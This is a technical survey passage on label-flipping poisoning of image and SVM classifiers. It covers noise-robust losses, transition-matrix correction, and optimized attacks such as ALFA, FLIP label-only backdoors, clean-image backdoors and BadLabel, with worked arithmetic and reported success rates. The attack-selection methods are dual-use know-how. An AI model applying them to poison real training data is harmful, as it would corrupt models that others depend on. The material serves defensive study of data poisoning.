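Networks can learn much more slowly with mean absolute error than with cross-entropy, and *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2018) traces this to the gradient. Cross-entropy weights each example by 1/p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the example's label, so an example with p = 0.01 gets a hundred times the weight of one the model already fits. This helps the network learn hard examples but also makes it fit wrong labels. Mean absolute error weights all examples equally, which protects against wrong labels but slows learning. On clean labels from CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs with 100 classes, a network trained with mean absolute error never got above 38.3% accuracy in 2,000 epochs, while cross-entropy reached 39.9% after seven.

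Zhang and Sabuncu's compromise is generalized cross-entropy:

ℓ = (1 − p^q) / q, with q between 0 and 1

This loss becomes cross-entropy as q approaches 0. At q = 1 it is 1 − p, which is half the mean absolute error. The weight on each example is p^(q−1), so at the usual setting of q = 0.7, an example with p = 0.01 gets a weight of about 4, compared with 100 under cross-entropy. The loss is also nearly symmetric at this setting, because its values across ten classes add up to between 11.4 and 12.9. Zhang and Sabuncu proved a correspondingly weaker guarantee, that symmetric noise can raise the clean risk of the best model by at most an amount that shrinks to zero as q approaches 1.

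They also tested a truncated version of the loss, which is constant wherever p is below 0.5. Examples in that range have zero gradient, so they stop influencing the model. In effect, the truncated loss has a small-loss filter built into it.

*Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* (2025) uses a "variation ratio" to measure how far a loss is from symmetric. The ratio equals 1 for a symmetric loss, and the paper proves bounds that tighten as the ratio falls. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives a general method for making a non-symmetric loss symmetric.

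### Correcting the loss with a transition matrix

A defender who knows the transition matrix can correct the loss for label noise, rather than only choose a tolerant one. *Learning with Noisy Labels*, by Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, derived a correction for two classes. Patrini and colleagues extended it to any number of classes and added a second kind of correction.

Suppose annotators record 20% of A examples as B and 10% of B examples as A. For some input, the model gives A a probability of 0.9. The cross-entropy loss is 0.105 if the label is A and 2.303 if the label is B.

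Backward correction replaces these two losses with new ones that give the right answer on average. Write a for the rate at which A becomes B and b for the rate at which B becomes A. The new loss for an example recorded as A is

[(1 − b) · ℓ(A) − a · ℓ(B)] / (1 − a − b) = (0.9 × 0.105 − 0.2 × 2.303) / 0.7 ≈ −0.522

The same formula with the classes exchanged gives 2.616 for an example recorded as B. If the input is truly an A, its expected corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.522) + 0.2 × 2.616 ≈ 0.105, which is the loss under the clean label. If it is truly a B, the expected corrected loss is 2.303, which also matches the clean loss. With more classes, the procedure multiplies the list of losses by the inverse of the transition matrix. The corrected loss equals the clean loss only on average over the random recorded labels, and a single corrected loss can be negative, like the −0.522 here.

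Forward correction changes the prediction, not the loss. The model's 0.9 for A implies that annotators would record A with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73, and training compares 0.73 with the recorded label. Since annotators record true A examples as A 80% of the time, the model fits them best by giving A a probability of 1. Patrini and colleagues proved that the best model under forward correction is also the best model on clean labels if the matrix has an inverse.

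Their experiments show how much accuracy depends on knowing the matrix. In one CIFAR-10 test, they relabelled 60% of the images in each of five classes as a similar class. Most labels in those classes were then wrong, and no symmetric loss is robust to that. A 32-layer network reached 53.6% accuracy with ordinary cross-entropy. With the true matrix, it reached 74.3% using backward correction and 87.6% using forward correction. When they estimated the matrix from the noisy data, forward correction reached 77.6%. On CIFAR-100 at the same noise level, correction reached 68.4% with the true matrix but only 15.9% with the estimated one, slightly worse than no correction.

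Zhang and Sabuncu compared most of these methods on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise. The class-dependent noise again affected only five classes.

| Loss | Accuracy, symmetric noise | Accuracy, class-dependent noise |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 81.9% | 80.1% |
| Mean absolute error | 67.0% | 45.5% |
| Generalized cross-entropy | 87.1% | 76.7% |
| Truncated version | 87.6% | 82.3% |
| Forward correction, true matrix | 85.1% | 88.1% |

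Mean absolute error does much worse here than in Ghosh and colleagues' tests. One likely reason is that Zhang and Sabuncu report each method at its best epoch on held-out data, so the network trained with cross-entropy is scored before it has memorised many wrong labels. The last column, where the wrong labels follow a pattern, matters more for an attack. There, generalized cross-entropy did worse than ordinary cross-entropy, the loss it was meant to improve on. Zhang and Sabuncu suggest that the network became confident in the wrong labels because they came from classes that look similar to the true ones.

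They also identify a limit on forward correction. If correct labels are in the majority, a network that can memorise every example individually minimises its training loss by giving each recorded label a probability of 1, as it would without the correction. Forward correction therefore depends on the network having to treat similar inputs alike.

### The term that does not cancel

For any set of flips and any loss, the total loss on the recorded labels splits into two parts:

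recorded loss = clean loss + Σ over flipped examples of [ℓ(ỹᵢ, f(xᵢ)) − ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))]

The symmetric-loss theorem relies on the flips being random. Random flips affect all kinds of examples equally, so the total loss on the flipped examples is, on average, a constant minus a fixed fraction of the clean loss. When an attacker chooses the flips, that total depends on how the model handles the chosen examples, and it can be lower for a bad model than for a good one.

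With two classes and zero-one loss, m flips give

recorded errors = true errors + m − 2 × (true errors on flipped examples)

When a model misclassifies a flipped example, its prediction matches the recorded label, so it gets credit for the error. If flips are random at rate ε, a fraction ε of any model's true errors falls on flipped examples, which gives the theorem's multiplier of 1 − 2ε. In the toy dataset, the attacker flips 30 labels in a group of 40 similar A examples, so almost all the credit goes to misclassifying that group.

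| Classifier | True errors | Errors against random flips | Errors against chosen flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on everything | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Calls the whole group B | 40 | about 65 | 10 |

With the chosen flips, the classifier with 40 true errors has a lower training loss than the perfect one. By the same formula, this happens in any two-class attack if more than half of a model's true errors fall on flipped examples, so 30 flips could give a model with as many as 59 true errors a lower loss than the perfect one.

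Ghosh and colleagues proved a version of the theorem for noise rates that vary from input to input, under two further conditions: the best model must have zero clean risk, and the noise rate must stay below (K − 1)/K at every input. With two classes, the limit is one half. The toy dataset's overall noise rate is only 3%, but the rate inside the group is 75%, which violates the second condition. Their theorem for class-conditional noise requires the correct label to be the most common one within each true class. The dataset easily meets that requirement, since 94% of A labels are correct, but the theorem does not apply because the flips are not class-conditional.

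A more robust loss can even make the outcome worse. Suppose again that the model can recognise the group but can't tell its members apart. The best prediction for the group under each loss is then easy to calculate from the recorded labels.

| Loss | Probability of B for the group, random flips | Probability of B for the group, chosen flips |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| Generalized cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | 0.0001 | 0.975 |
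| Mean absolute error | 0 | 1 |

Cross-entropy trains the model to reproduce the label frequencies, while mean absolute error trains it to put all its probability on the majority label. With random flips, this removes the remaining doubt about the correct answer, but with chosen flips it removes the only sign that anything is wrong. A cross-entropy model that gives the majority label a probability of 0.75 is at least visibly less sure about the group than about its other examples. The truncated loss has the same effect, because the group's ten correct labels stop influencing training once the model's probability for A drops below 0.5.

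These are the best predictions for each loss, and real training may take a while to reach them. Suppose that, early on, the network gives every A example, including the group, a probability of 0.95 for A. If it relies only on features that all A examples share, the 30 flipped labels pull it toward B and the other 470 pull it toward A. With cross-entropy, the pulls have sizes 28.5 and 23.5, so the net pull is toward B. With generalized cross-entropy, they are 3.5 and 22.7, so the net pull is strongly toward A. A robust loss could therefore delay the attack's effect until the network learns features specific to the group. After that, only the group's ten correct labels counter the flips, which outweigh them under either loss. Zhang and Sabuncu found that larger values of q delayed overfitting to random noise, but whether the delay would outlast a normal training run on deliberately chosen flips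 would have to be tested.

### Would the exact transition matrix help?

A defender might hope that the true matrix works better, since it helped networks learn despite 60% noise in Patrini and colleagues' experiments. In the toy dataset, annotators appear to record A as B 6% of the time and never record B as A, so a = 0.06 and b = 0. Backward-corrected zero-one loss then has the following values.

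| | Model predicts A | Model predicts B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as A | −0.064 | 1.064 |
| Recorded as B | 1 | 0 |

Under random flips, the correct classifier has a total corrected loss of 0, and the one that calls the group B has a total of about 40. Both figures equal the true number of errors, as the theory promises. Under chosen flips, the correct classifier still scores 0. The other one scores

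460 × (−0.064) + 10 × 1.064 + 30 × 0 ≈ −18.7

so training still prefers it. The correction has reduced its advantage only from 20 errors to 18.7.

Forward correction also leaves the model predicting B. To match the group's recorded labels, which are 25% A, the model must give A a probability p such that 0.94 × p = 0.25. It therefore gives A 0.27 and B 0.73, compared with 0.75 for B under uncorrected cross-entropy. The smallest successful attack flips 21 labels in the group. Even then, with the matrix adjusted to match, the corrected model still predicts B, by 50.4% to 49.6%.

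So little changes because, as Natarajan and colleagues showed, class-conditional noise with two classes only moves the best classifier's cutoff. Here, correcting for the noise means predicting A when more than 47% of the recorded labels are A, instead of 50%. This changes predictions for borderline inputs, but not for the group, where only 25% of the recorded labels are A. Natarajan and colleagues introduce noisy labels with the example of an adversary who deliberately corrupts them, but their analysis assumes that each label flips independently, at a rate that depends only on its class.

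A separate matrix for the group would correct the error. If the defender knew that 75% of the group's A labels had become B, the recorded 25% would imply a probability of 1 for A. But the defender would have to know where the attack is to build that matrix. Even a separate matrix fails if the attacker flips all 40 labels, because every example in the group would then be labeled B, whether its true class was A or B. The matrix's two rows would be identical, so it would have no inverse.

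In practice the defender would have to estimate the matrix, and the standard method would detect no noise. Patrini and colleagues train a model on the noisy labels, take the input it assigns to each class most confidently as that class's "perfect example", and use the model's probabilities for that input as the error rates. Under random flips, a typical A example would get the correct rates, 94% A and 6% B. Under chosen flips, the most confident A examples lie outside the group, where every label is right. A model that had learned the label frequencies would give these examples a 100% probability of A, so the estimated matrix would make no correction.

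### What experiments cover

Recent tests of robust losses go beyond random flips, but mostly by adding honest human errors. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) evaluates several losses, including generalized cross-entropy, on uniform noise and on crowd-labelled versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions* uses symmetric, asymmetric and natural noise. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) also includes crowd-labelled CIFAR-100, and notes that designers of robust losses commonly assume all examples of a class come from the same distribution. An attacker who targets 40 similar-looking examples exploits the failure of that assumption. Human errors also depend on the image, so these tests are harder than random noise, but the annotators weren't trying to push the share of wrong labels in one group past 50%.

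In *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022), Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues calculated that label flips should do the most harm on examples far from any class boundary, where the true class is most obvious. On synthetic two-dimensional data, flipping these labels significantly reduced a neural network's accuracy at noise rates of 10% and 20%, while random flips at the same rates had little effect.

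Their image experiments included symmetric cross-entropy, which adds a noise-tolerant term to the ordinary loss, but used a milder kind of noise that depended on how closely each image resembled other classes. This noise was sometimes more harmful than class-conditional noise and sometimes less. At 20% noise on CIFAR-10, accuracy under the two differed by about a point at most. At 40%, making the flips depend on the image lowered accuracy from 82.7% to 77.7% when each class's labels could be flipped to two other classes, but raised it from 57.4% to 74.7% when they could be flipped to only one. The damage depends on whether the wrong labels form a local majority, which happens only by chance when flips are based on resemblance.

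*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) tested optimized label flips against robust aggregation. This defence leaves the loss unchanged but combines the gradients from different parts of the data in a way that limits the influence of outliers. Optimized flips reduced accuracy under both aggregation rules tested, even though the attack targeted plain averaging, and random flips were consistently weaker. The attacker could choose new flips in every training round, which is more power than someone who labels a dataset once has.

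There is no evidence on whether a noise-robust loss cancels the effect of label-only backdoors. Dey and Islam tested only defences that delete suspicious examples and retrain. Past a certain point, they found, catching more flips no longer reduced the attack success rate, and they suggest a robust loss that could tolerate the remaining flips as a promising next step. The BadLabel experiments included one robust loss, Peer Loss, but the flips in those experiments were designed to lower overall accuracy rather than to plant a trigger.

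## How does an attacker choose which labels to flip?

The attacker in the toy dataset could choose easily because there were 40 look-alikes, 30 labels could be flipped, and the model was sure to learn whichever label most of the look-alikes carried. Real datasets have no such obvious target. An attacker with 50,000 photographs has to work out which labels, changed together, would make a network go wrong in the desired way, and the only sure test is to train the network on the changed labels.

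### A problem inside a problem

The task consists of two optimizations, one nested in the other:

outer: choose ỹ, with at most m labels changed, to maximise harm(f_ỹ)

inner: f_ỹ = the model f that minimises (1/n) · Σ ℓ(ỹᵢ, f(xᵢ))

The inner problem is the victim's ordinary training, which the attacker can influence only through the labels. For an attacker who wants a useless model, harm is the error rate on clean data. For a backdoor, Jha and colleagues define harm as the attack success rate plus λ times the clean accuracy. A larger λ puts more weight on keeping the model accurate on clean data, so that nobody becomes suspicious.

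In *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (2012), Xiao, Xiao and Eckert formulated the problem this way for two classes and tried to solve it by brute force. There are over 7 × 10³⁰ ways to pick 20 labels out of 300, and each needs its own trained classifier. They stopped the program after a month on a 12-core workstation. For 1,500 flips among the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, the number of combinations has more than 2,900 digits, even without counting the choice of one of nine wrong classes for each flip. There is no known shortcut, as even the simplest nested problems, with linear objectives at both levels, are NP-hard.

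Picking flips one at a time does not work well either, because the effect of each flip depends on the others. In the toy dataset, flipping up to 19 labels in the group of 40 changes no predictions, but the 21st flip makes all 40 predictions wrong. An attacker who tested each of these flips alone and counted mistakes would see no benefit from any of them.

A smoother measure of harm helps a little. If the model again reproduces the label frequencies and we measure harm by the total cross-entropy against the true labels, one flip in the group does 1.01 units of harm, compared with 1.00 for a flip among the other 460 members of class A. Thirty flips in the group do 55.5 units, compared with 31.0 if they are spread over the 460. Almost all the advantage of targeting the group comes from flips that reinforce one another, which a ranking of single flips would miss.

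Choosing which labels to flip is easy when the flips don't interact. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) treats models whose score for a test input is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that don't depend on the labels. Each flip therefore narrows the gap between the correct class and the attacker's class by a fixed amount. If the gap is 1.0 and the available flips would narrow it by 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, the attacker takes the largest first and needs three. The paper proves that this sorting method gives the smallest possible set of flips for a single test input. Sorting is not enough when each flip contributes a vector and the vectors must add up to a target, as in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026).

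For ordinary models, attackers have to approximate the best set of flips. A common method is to let each label take a fractional value during the search, so that the attacker can follow a gradient, and then round it to a class at the end. Zhao and colleagues describe an attack of this type whose flips also harm models that the attacker never saw. *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (2026), which studies networks that classify linked items, instead simulates an attacker who first picks the items and then gives each one the label with the highest loss.

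### Attacks on support vector machines

The early attacks targeted support vector machines, which separate two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin on either side. The boundary is straight with a linear kernel, but with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel it depends on similarity to individual training examples and can bend around small clusters.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) showed in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* that flipping labels could subvert support vector machines. Their attack generates many candidate sets of flips and keeps the one that causes the most test errors. It favours examples that the clean model classifies reliably, since flipping one of those moves the model's boundary furthest. It also draws a random boundary and favours examples of one class on one side and of the other class on the opposite side, so that the flips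 together rotate the model's boundary.

ALFA, the attack by Xiao and colleagues from 2012, replaces the random candidates with an optimization. It looks for labels that the clean model fits badly but that a model trained on them would fit well. Apart from a penalty on complicated models, it minimises

(loss of the new model on the new labels) − (loss of the clean model on the new labels)

The loss under the clean model is large when the flipped labels are clearly wrong. The loss under the attacked model is small only when one model can fit the wrong labels together. In the toy dataset, a scattered flip has a loss of 3.00 under either model, so it gains the attacker nothing. A flip in the group of 40 has a loss of 3.00 under the clean model but only 0.29 under the attacked one. ALFA alternates between training the new model on a given set of flips and choosing the best flips for that model.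 It usually converges within ten rounds, which took about three seconds for 300 examples.

Xiao and colleagues compared ALFA with random flips and two other rules. "Nearest first" flips the examples closest to the boundary, imitating a careless annotator who gets the hard cases wrong. "Furthest first" flips the easiest cases, imitating a malicious annotator who has no optimizer. They ran all four methods on ten public datasets and recorded the share of labels each had to flip before the classifier was wrong half the time, which is no better than guessing when the two classes are the same size. These are the averages across the datasets, with 200 training examples each.

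| How the flips are chosen | Linear kernel | RBF kernel |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 41.6% | 26.9% |
| Nearest to the boundary first | 70.8% | 62.9% |
| Furthest from the boundary first | 27.5% | 17.2% |
| ALFA | 27.3% | 11.0% |

The careless annotator did far less damage than random flipping. Human mistakes tend to fall near the boundary, where they harm these classifiers least, which matters for any defence tested on realistic human noise.

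With a linear kernel, ALFA was hardly better than flipping the easiest cases, because a straight boundary can only shift or tilt, and flipping the easiest cases already tilts it about as far as ALFA does. An RBF kernel gives the attacker more to exploit, and ALFA needed about two-fifths as many flips as random selection.

The RBF percentages are low partly because some models were already inaccurate before any labels were flipped. On three of the ten datasets, the plotted error rates begin at 35% or more, so the attack needed few flips to reach 50%. The required share of flipped labels also rose with the amount of data. On one forest-cover dataset, ALFA needed to flip 1.4% of the labels with 100 training examples and 3.9% with 300. These percentages are therefore not a reliable guide to a dataset of 50,000 examples.

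Comparisons at a fixed budget avoid the first of these problems. On a synthetic dataset with a curved boundary and 100 training examples, 20 flips chosen by ALFA raised the RBF classifier's error from 5.1% to 40.8%, while 20 random flips hardly changed it. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, repeated the experiment with 200 examples, 20 flips and several new attacks. The strongest attack, which grows clusters of flips and keeps the clusters whose flips do the most harm together, raised the error from 2.5% to 21.75%. No attack was best everywhere, and two of the new ones beat ALFA when the true boundary was straight but not when it was curved.

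Their results also count against using kernels with bounded values, such as the RBF kernel, as a defence. The RBF kernel's more flexible boundary turned out to be easier for flipped labels to distort. Earlier theory had recommended bounded kernels because a bound limits how far any single corrupted example can move the model, but that theory concerns an attacker who can alter the inputs without limit. A label-flipper instead changes the labels of many ordinary inputs at once.

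Biggio and colleagues proposed a defence that corrects the table of similarities the classifier learns from. When Xiao and colleagues tested it in 2012, it withstood random flips, but ALFA still greatly reduced its performance.

### FLIP: imitating a backdoored model

All of these attacks aim to reduce overall accuracy. A backdoor attack that only flips labels must instead make the model respond to a trigger that appears nowhere in its training images. FLIP, the attack by Jha and colleagues, does this by choosing flips that copy the effect triggered images would have had on the model.

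The attacker first trains an "expert" model with a conventional backdoor, using trucks that carry the trigger and the label "deer". The victim never receives this model or its images. The attacker saves the expert's weights at intervals during training and, from a saved point θ, compares two single training steps:

- The expert's own step, on a batch that includes triggered trucks, leads to weights θ′.
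- A step on the same batch with clean photographs in place of the triggered ones, and with labels that FLIP can adjust, leads to weights φ′.

FLIP then adjusts the labels to reduce

‖θ′ − φ′‖² / ‖θ′ − θ‖²

which is the squared distance between the two endpoints, relative to the size of the expert's step. If this were zero at every step, training on clean images would retrace the expert's path exactly and end with the same backdoor. The match is imperfect in practice, but this approach saves an enormous amount of computation. A direct solution would have to trace the effect of every label through the whole of training, whereas FLIP traces it through one step at a time. Jha and colleagues estimate that an attacker could compute a set of flips in just under an hour on one graphics processor.

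During this search, each label is a set of class probabilities. At the end, FLIP ranks the images by how much more weight the search has given to a wrong class than to the true one, and flips the labels of the top m images.

The linear model from the discussion of early learning gives some intuition for why clean photographs can stand in for triggered ones. In that model, changing a truck's label to "deer" adds that photograph to the weights for "deer". The attacker cannot put the trigger into any photograph but can pick photographs whose sum resembles the trigger.

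In a deep network, however, resemblance between pixels helps the attacker little. Jha and colleagues tested a rule that flips the labels of the trucks whose pixels most closely match the trigger. With 1,500 flips, its attack success rate was 32.0%, not much above the 23.0% for trucks picked at random. FLIP itself fell to 22.4% when the expert was an untrained network, but reached 86.8% when the expert had trained for a single pass through the data. So the resemblance that matters seems to be in the features a network learns.

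The main experiments used a wave pattern as the trigger and a small image network, ResNet-32, as both expert and victim. The random rule relabels randomly chosen images of trucks as deer.

| Labels flipped | Attack success, FLIP | Attack success, random | Clean accuracy, FLIP | Clean accuracy, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (1%) | 87.2% | 7.7% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 99.4% | 16.2% | 90.7% | 91.0% |
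| 1,500 (3%) | 99.8% | 23.0% | 89.9% | 90.0% |

Accuracy was 92.4% with clean labels, and 1,000 flips lowered it by 1.7 points. Random flips lowered it nearly as much but achieved little for the attacker. A victim could not tell the two kinds of flips apart by comparing test accuracies.

FLIP needs a minimum number of flips to work. Its success rate was only 12.4% with 150 flips, but 54.9% with 300. It also works when the attacker wants the trigger to make the model classify images of any class as deer, with a success rate of 95.6% at 1,500 flips.

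Dey and Islam's rerun closely matched the truck-to-deer result. They also tried 1,500 flips on three other pairs of classes, with success rates of 99.4% for cars to trucks, 94.7% for dogs to cats and 94.4% for cats to dogs. FLIP also flips labels outside the chosen pair, because it scores every image in the dataset against every wrong class. Of the 1,500 flips in the truck-to-deer attack, 1,297 were on trucks and 1,209 assigned the label "deer". Flips concentrate on one pair of classes only because the search tends to find useful flips there.

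The attack's success depends heavily on the trigger. With three altered pixels in place of the wave, FLIP reached 21.2% at 1,000 flips and 29.9% at 1,500. A high-contrast patch in each of the four corners outperformed the wave, reaching 95.3% at only 300 flips. When Dey and Islam put the patch in one corner, they measured 32.4% at 1,500 flips, against 99.9% for the four-corner version. Their experiment was not an exact replication, but the result fits the same pattern. Presumably, ordinary photographs contain many ripples and sharp edges that an attacker can exploit by flipping labels, but very little that resembles three particular off-colour pixels.

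An attacker who supplies probabilities instead of class names can be even harder to detect. In the knowledge-distillation version of the attack, Jha and colleagues mixed each true label with the optimized one. With 80% of the weight on the true label, the wave trigger still succeeded 99.0% of the time. Every label in that dataset gives its true class a probability of at least 0.8, so someone who checked only the top class would find no wrong labels.

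### What the attacker has to know

The results so far assume that the attacker knows the victim's network and all the training images. Knowing the network matters less than one might expect. The table gives attack success rates with 1,500 flips and the wave trigger.

| Attacker's expert | Victim's network | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | ResNet-32 | 99.8% |
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-32 | 95.2% |
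| ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | 82.4% |
| ResNet-32 | ResNet-18 | 98.0% |
| VGG-19 | VGG-19 | 69.5% |
| ResNet-32 | VGG-19 | 63.0% |

A ResNet-18 was more vulnerable to flips computed on the other network than to those computed on its own architecture. VGG-19, an older and much larger design, resisted both sets about equally. The victim's architecture therefore affects the outcome more than the attacker's knowledge of it. Jha and colleagues suggest that a flip's usefulness depends on the images and the trigger, and only weakly on the model.

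Flips transferred less well in the hardest test, which used flips computed on a small ResNet to train only the final layer of a large pretrained vision transformer. The success rate fell to 40%, which is still worryingly high, because most of the network was not trained on the corrupted labels and the flips could not affect its features. Results were also mixed on datasets with more classes. With 1,500 flips, the success rate against a ResNet-18 was 95.3% on CIFAR-100 but 57.0% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

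Knowledge of the images matters much more. When the attacker could see and relabel only a random part of CIFAR-10, the success rate at 1,500 flips was 98.5% with 80% of the images, 92.4% with 60%, 74.1% with 40% and 21.8% with 20%, which is about the rate for random relabelling. One likely reason for the low rate at 20% is that the attacker has too few trucks to relabel. A fifth of CIFAR-10 contains only about 1,000 trucks, and the full attack flips nearly 1,300.

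Splitting labelling among many workers helps because a worker who sees a tenth of the images can still flip labels but has few useful ones to choose from. It doesn't protect against attackers who can pool what they see, or against a single labelling company or teacher model that handles the whole dataset.

### Relabelling a natural feature

An attacker can also choose which labels to flip without an expert model. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes an attack in which the attacker picks a feature that some training images already have and gives all of those images the same wrong label. In the paper's example, if every photograph taken on a cloudy day carries the attacker's label, a network may learn to associate clouds with that class.

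This is the same attack as the one on the group of 40, but the group spans several classes. It works best when the flip budget covers every image with the feature, since the network learns the opposite association from any that keep their correct labels. The feature must also be simple enough for the network to learn before it finds another pattern that fits the labels. To use the backdoor on arbitrary images, the attacker must be able to add the feature with a small edit.

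Clouds are hard to add discreetly, so the experiments used a simpler feature, a high weighted sum of the pixels in the image's bottom-right corner (a 3 × 3 square in CIFAR-10). The attacker computes this sum for each image and relabels the 5% with the highest sums as a chosen class. The attacker needs the images but no knowledge of the victim's network. The experiments separately measured how often the model assigns the chosen class to test images that already have the feature and to images that the attacker edits to add it. A clean model would do so about 10% of the time in both cases.

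| Dataset and network | Images that already have the feature | Edited images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 89.9% | 48.2% |
| CIFAR-10, small vision transformer | 62.7% | 39.1% |
| MNIST, fully connected network | 61.1% | 76.6% |

This backdoor is much weaker than FLIP's when a similar share of CIFAR-10 labels is flipped. With 2% of labels flipped, most edited images failed to trigger it, although images that already had the feature often did. The paper also acknowledges that heavy data augmentation, which distorts or partly covers the training images, could break the pattern. Since the feature sits in nine fixed pixels, even modest cropping might break it. FLIP's experiments routinely included random crops and mirror images.

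The simpler attack is harder to see in class totals, however. FLIP relabelled about a quarter of all the truck images, while the simpler attack relabelled roughly similar numbers from every class except the target, so each lost only around one image in twenty. That looks like an ordinary low rate of confusion, except that all the wrong labels name the same class.

### What the choice adds

In some studies of "label-flipping attacks", the attacker does not choose which labels to flip. Bhargava and Stamp (2025), in *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, trained ten types of model to sort malicious software into seven families, then flipped between 10% and 100% of the labels in each family. A basic neural network was the most robust, closely followed by a support vector machine, with almost no loss of accuracy until more than 60% of labels were wrong. A random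 forest, which combines many decision trees, was the least robust.

But they selected the flips at random, and with seven classes the result is roughly what the theory of random noise predicts. When 60% of the labels are flipped, 40% of the samples in each family still have the correct label, and each of the six wrong labels appears on only 10% if the flips are spread evenly. The support vector machine, which held up well here, is the type of model that ALFA reduced to guessing by flipping 11% of the labels on average. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but how models rank under random flips is poor evidence of how they would rank under flips chosen by an attacker.

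An attacker can improve on random noise across the dataset simply by choosing one class to attack, which needs no optimizer. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) relabels trucks as cars in the training data of an audio classifier. With 48 flips, 0.5% of the labels, the model misclassified 95.7% of trucks as cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Destroying a class that makes up 3% of the data can lower overall accuracy by at most three percentage points, so attacks on rare classes are harder to notice from that metric.

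The exact figures are harder to accept. Forty-eight flips would be only about a sixth of the trucks, well short of a majority. Losing nearly all the trucks should also have caused a drop of almost three points, but the paper reports no drop, which it attributes to variation between training runs. The result needs to be replicated.

An attacker who only wants to cause errors can flip fewer labels by choosing them carefully. ALFA did as much damage by flipping 11% of the labels as random flipping did with 27%, though an attacker able to flip enough labels could match it at random.

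Flipping more labels at random does not produce a backdoor like FLIP's. Random relabelling of trucks as deer reached a 42.9% success rate with 2,500 flips and 94.9% with 5,000. CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 trucks in its training set, so 5,000 flips label every truck "deer", and the model calls trucks deer whether or not the trigger is there. Its clean accuracy fell to 83.0%, about what to expect from a model that gets one class in ten entirely wrong.

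## What happens to noise-robust training when the flips are optimized?

Most attacks of this kind assume that the victim uses ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues instead designed BadLabel to defeat DivideMix and other noise-robust methods, which are built to tolerate some wrong labels. BadLabel chooses flips so that a network's losses on wrong labels look like its losses on correct ones. At high flip rates, several of the best noise-robust methods then produce lower accuracy than ordinary training.

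### Which labels BadLabel flips

BadLabel starts from a label-flipping attack on ordinary training. The attack treats each label as a set of adjustable numbers, one per class, and moves them in the direction that raises a classifier's loss. With labels in this form, cross-entropy is

ℓ = −Σ yₖ · log pₖ

where yₖ is the weight that the label puts on class k and pₖ is the classifier's probability for that class. Adding a little weight to class k raises the loss at a rate of −log pₖ, so the push is strongest toward the class that the classifier rates least likely. The table works this out for two invented photographs of trucks, one clear and one that could pass for an automobile.

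| Class | Clear truck: probability | Clear truck: −log p | Ambiguous truck: probability | Ambiguous truck: −log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.970 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Automobile | 0.025 | 3.69 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Ship | 0.004 | 5.52 | 0.04 | 3.22 |
| Frog | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

Relabelling the clear truck as a frog raises the loss by 6.88, while relabelling the ambiguous truck as a frog raises it by only 3.91. The typical honest mistake, calling the ambiguous truck an automobile, raises it by 0.11. An attacker who can flip only a limited number of labels therefore chooses clear examples, which lie far from any class boundary. Xiao and colleagues' "furthest first" rule picked similar examples for support vector machines.

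The same arithmetic explains the clusters. Two clear images of trucks that look alike get nearly the same probabilities, so flipping either label helps the attacker about equally, and the same wrong class is the best choice for both. The attack therefore tends to flip both or neither. Across the whole dataset, this produces dense patches of similar images that all carry the same wrong label, like the group of 40 in the toy dataset but much larger.

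### Why the network learns the wrong labels first

When flips are random, a network first learns the patterns shared within each true class and memorises the wrong labels later. Zhang and colleagues found that BadLabel reverses this order, so the network fits the wrong labels before the correct ones. Under BadLabel, a group of similar trucks all labelled "frog" is itself a shared pattern that is easy to learn, while many of the remaining correct labels belong to images nearer the class boundaries, which take longer to learn.

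Their results for ordinary training, with no defence, show how much this matters. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the best and last epochs.

| Labels flipped | Random flips, best epoch | Random flips, last epoch | BadLabel, best epoch | BadLabel, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85.21% | 82.55% | 76.76% | 75.31% |
| 40% | 79.90% | 64.79% | 58.79% | 55.72% |
| 60% | 69.79% | 41.43% | 39.64% | 35.66% |
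| 80% | 43.00% | 17.20% | 17.80% | 13.44% |

By the last epoch, random flips have done nearly as much damage as BadLabel, with a difference of only six points when 60% of labels are flipped. The best epochs are 30 points apart, because a network trained on random flips goes through an early period in which it has learned the true classes and few of the wrong labels. Stopping at the ideal moment gains 28 points with random flips but only four with BadLabel, which leaves hardly any such period. For random flips, *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* proves that a network stopped at the end of the first stage of training has a very small test error, but chosen flips seem to remove that stage.

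Most methods that select trustworthy examples depend on it, as *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) points out.

### What a reversed filter keeps

If the order reverses completely, a small-loss filter keeps the wrong labels and throws away correct ones. How bad this is depends on the flip rate. Suppose that a filter knows the true share of wrong labels, ε, and discards that share of each batch, as Co-teaching does. In the worst case everything it discards is correct, so the wrong labels make up this fraction of what it keeps:

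ε / (1 − ε), up to a maximum of 1

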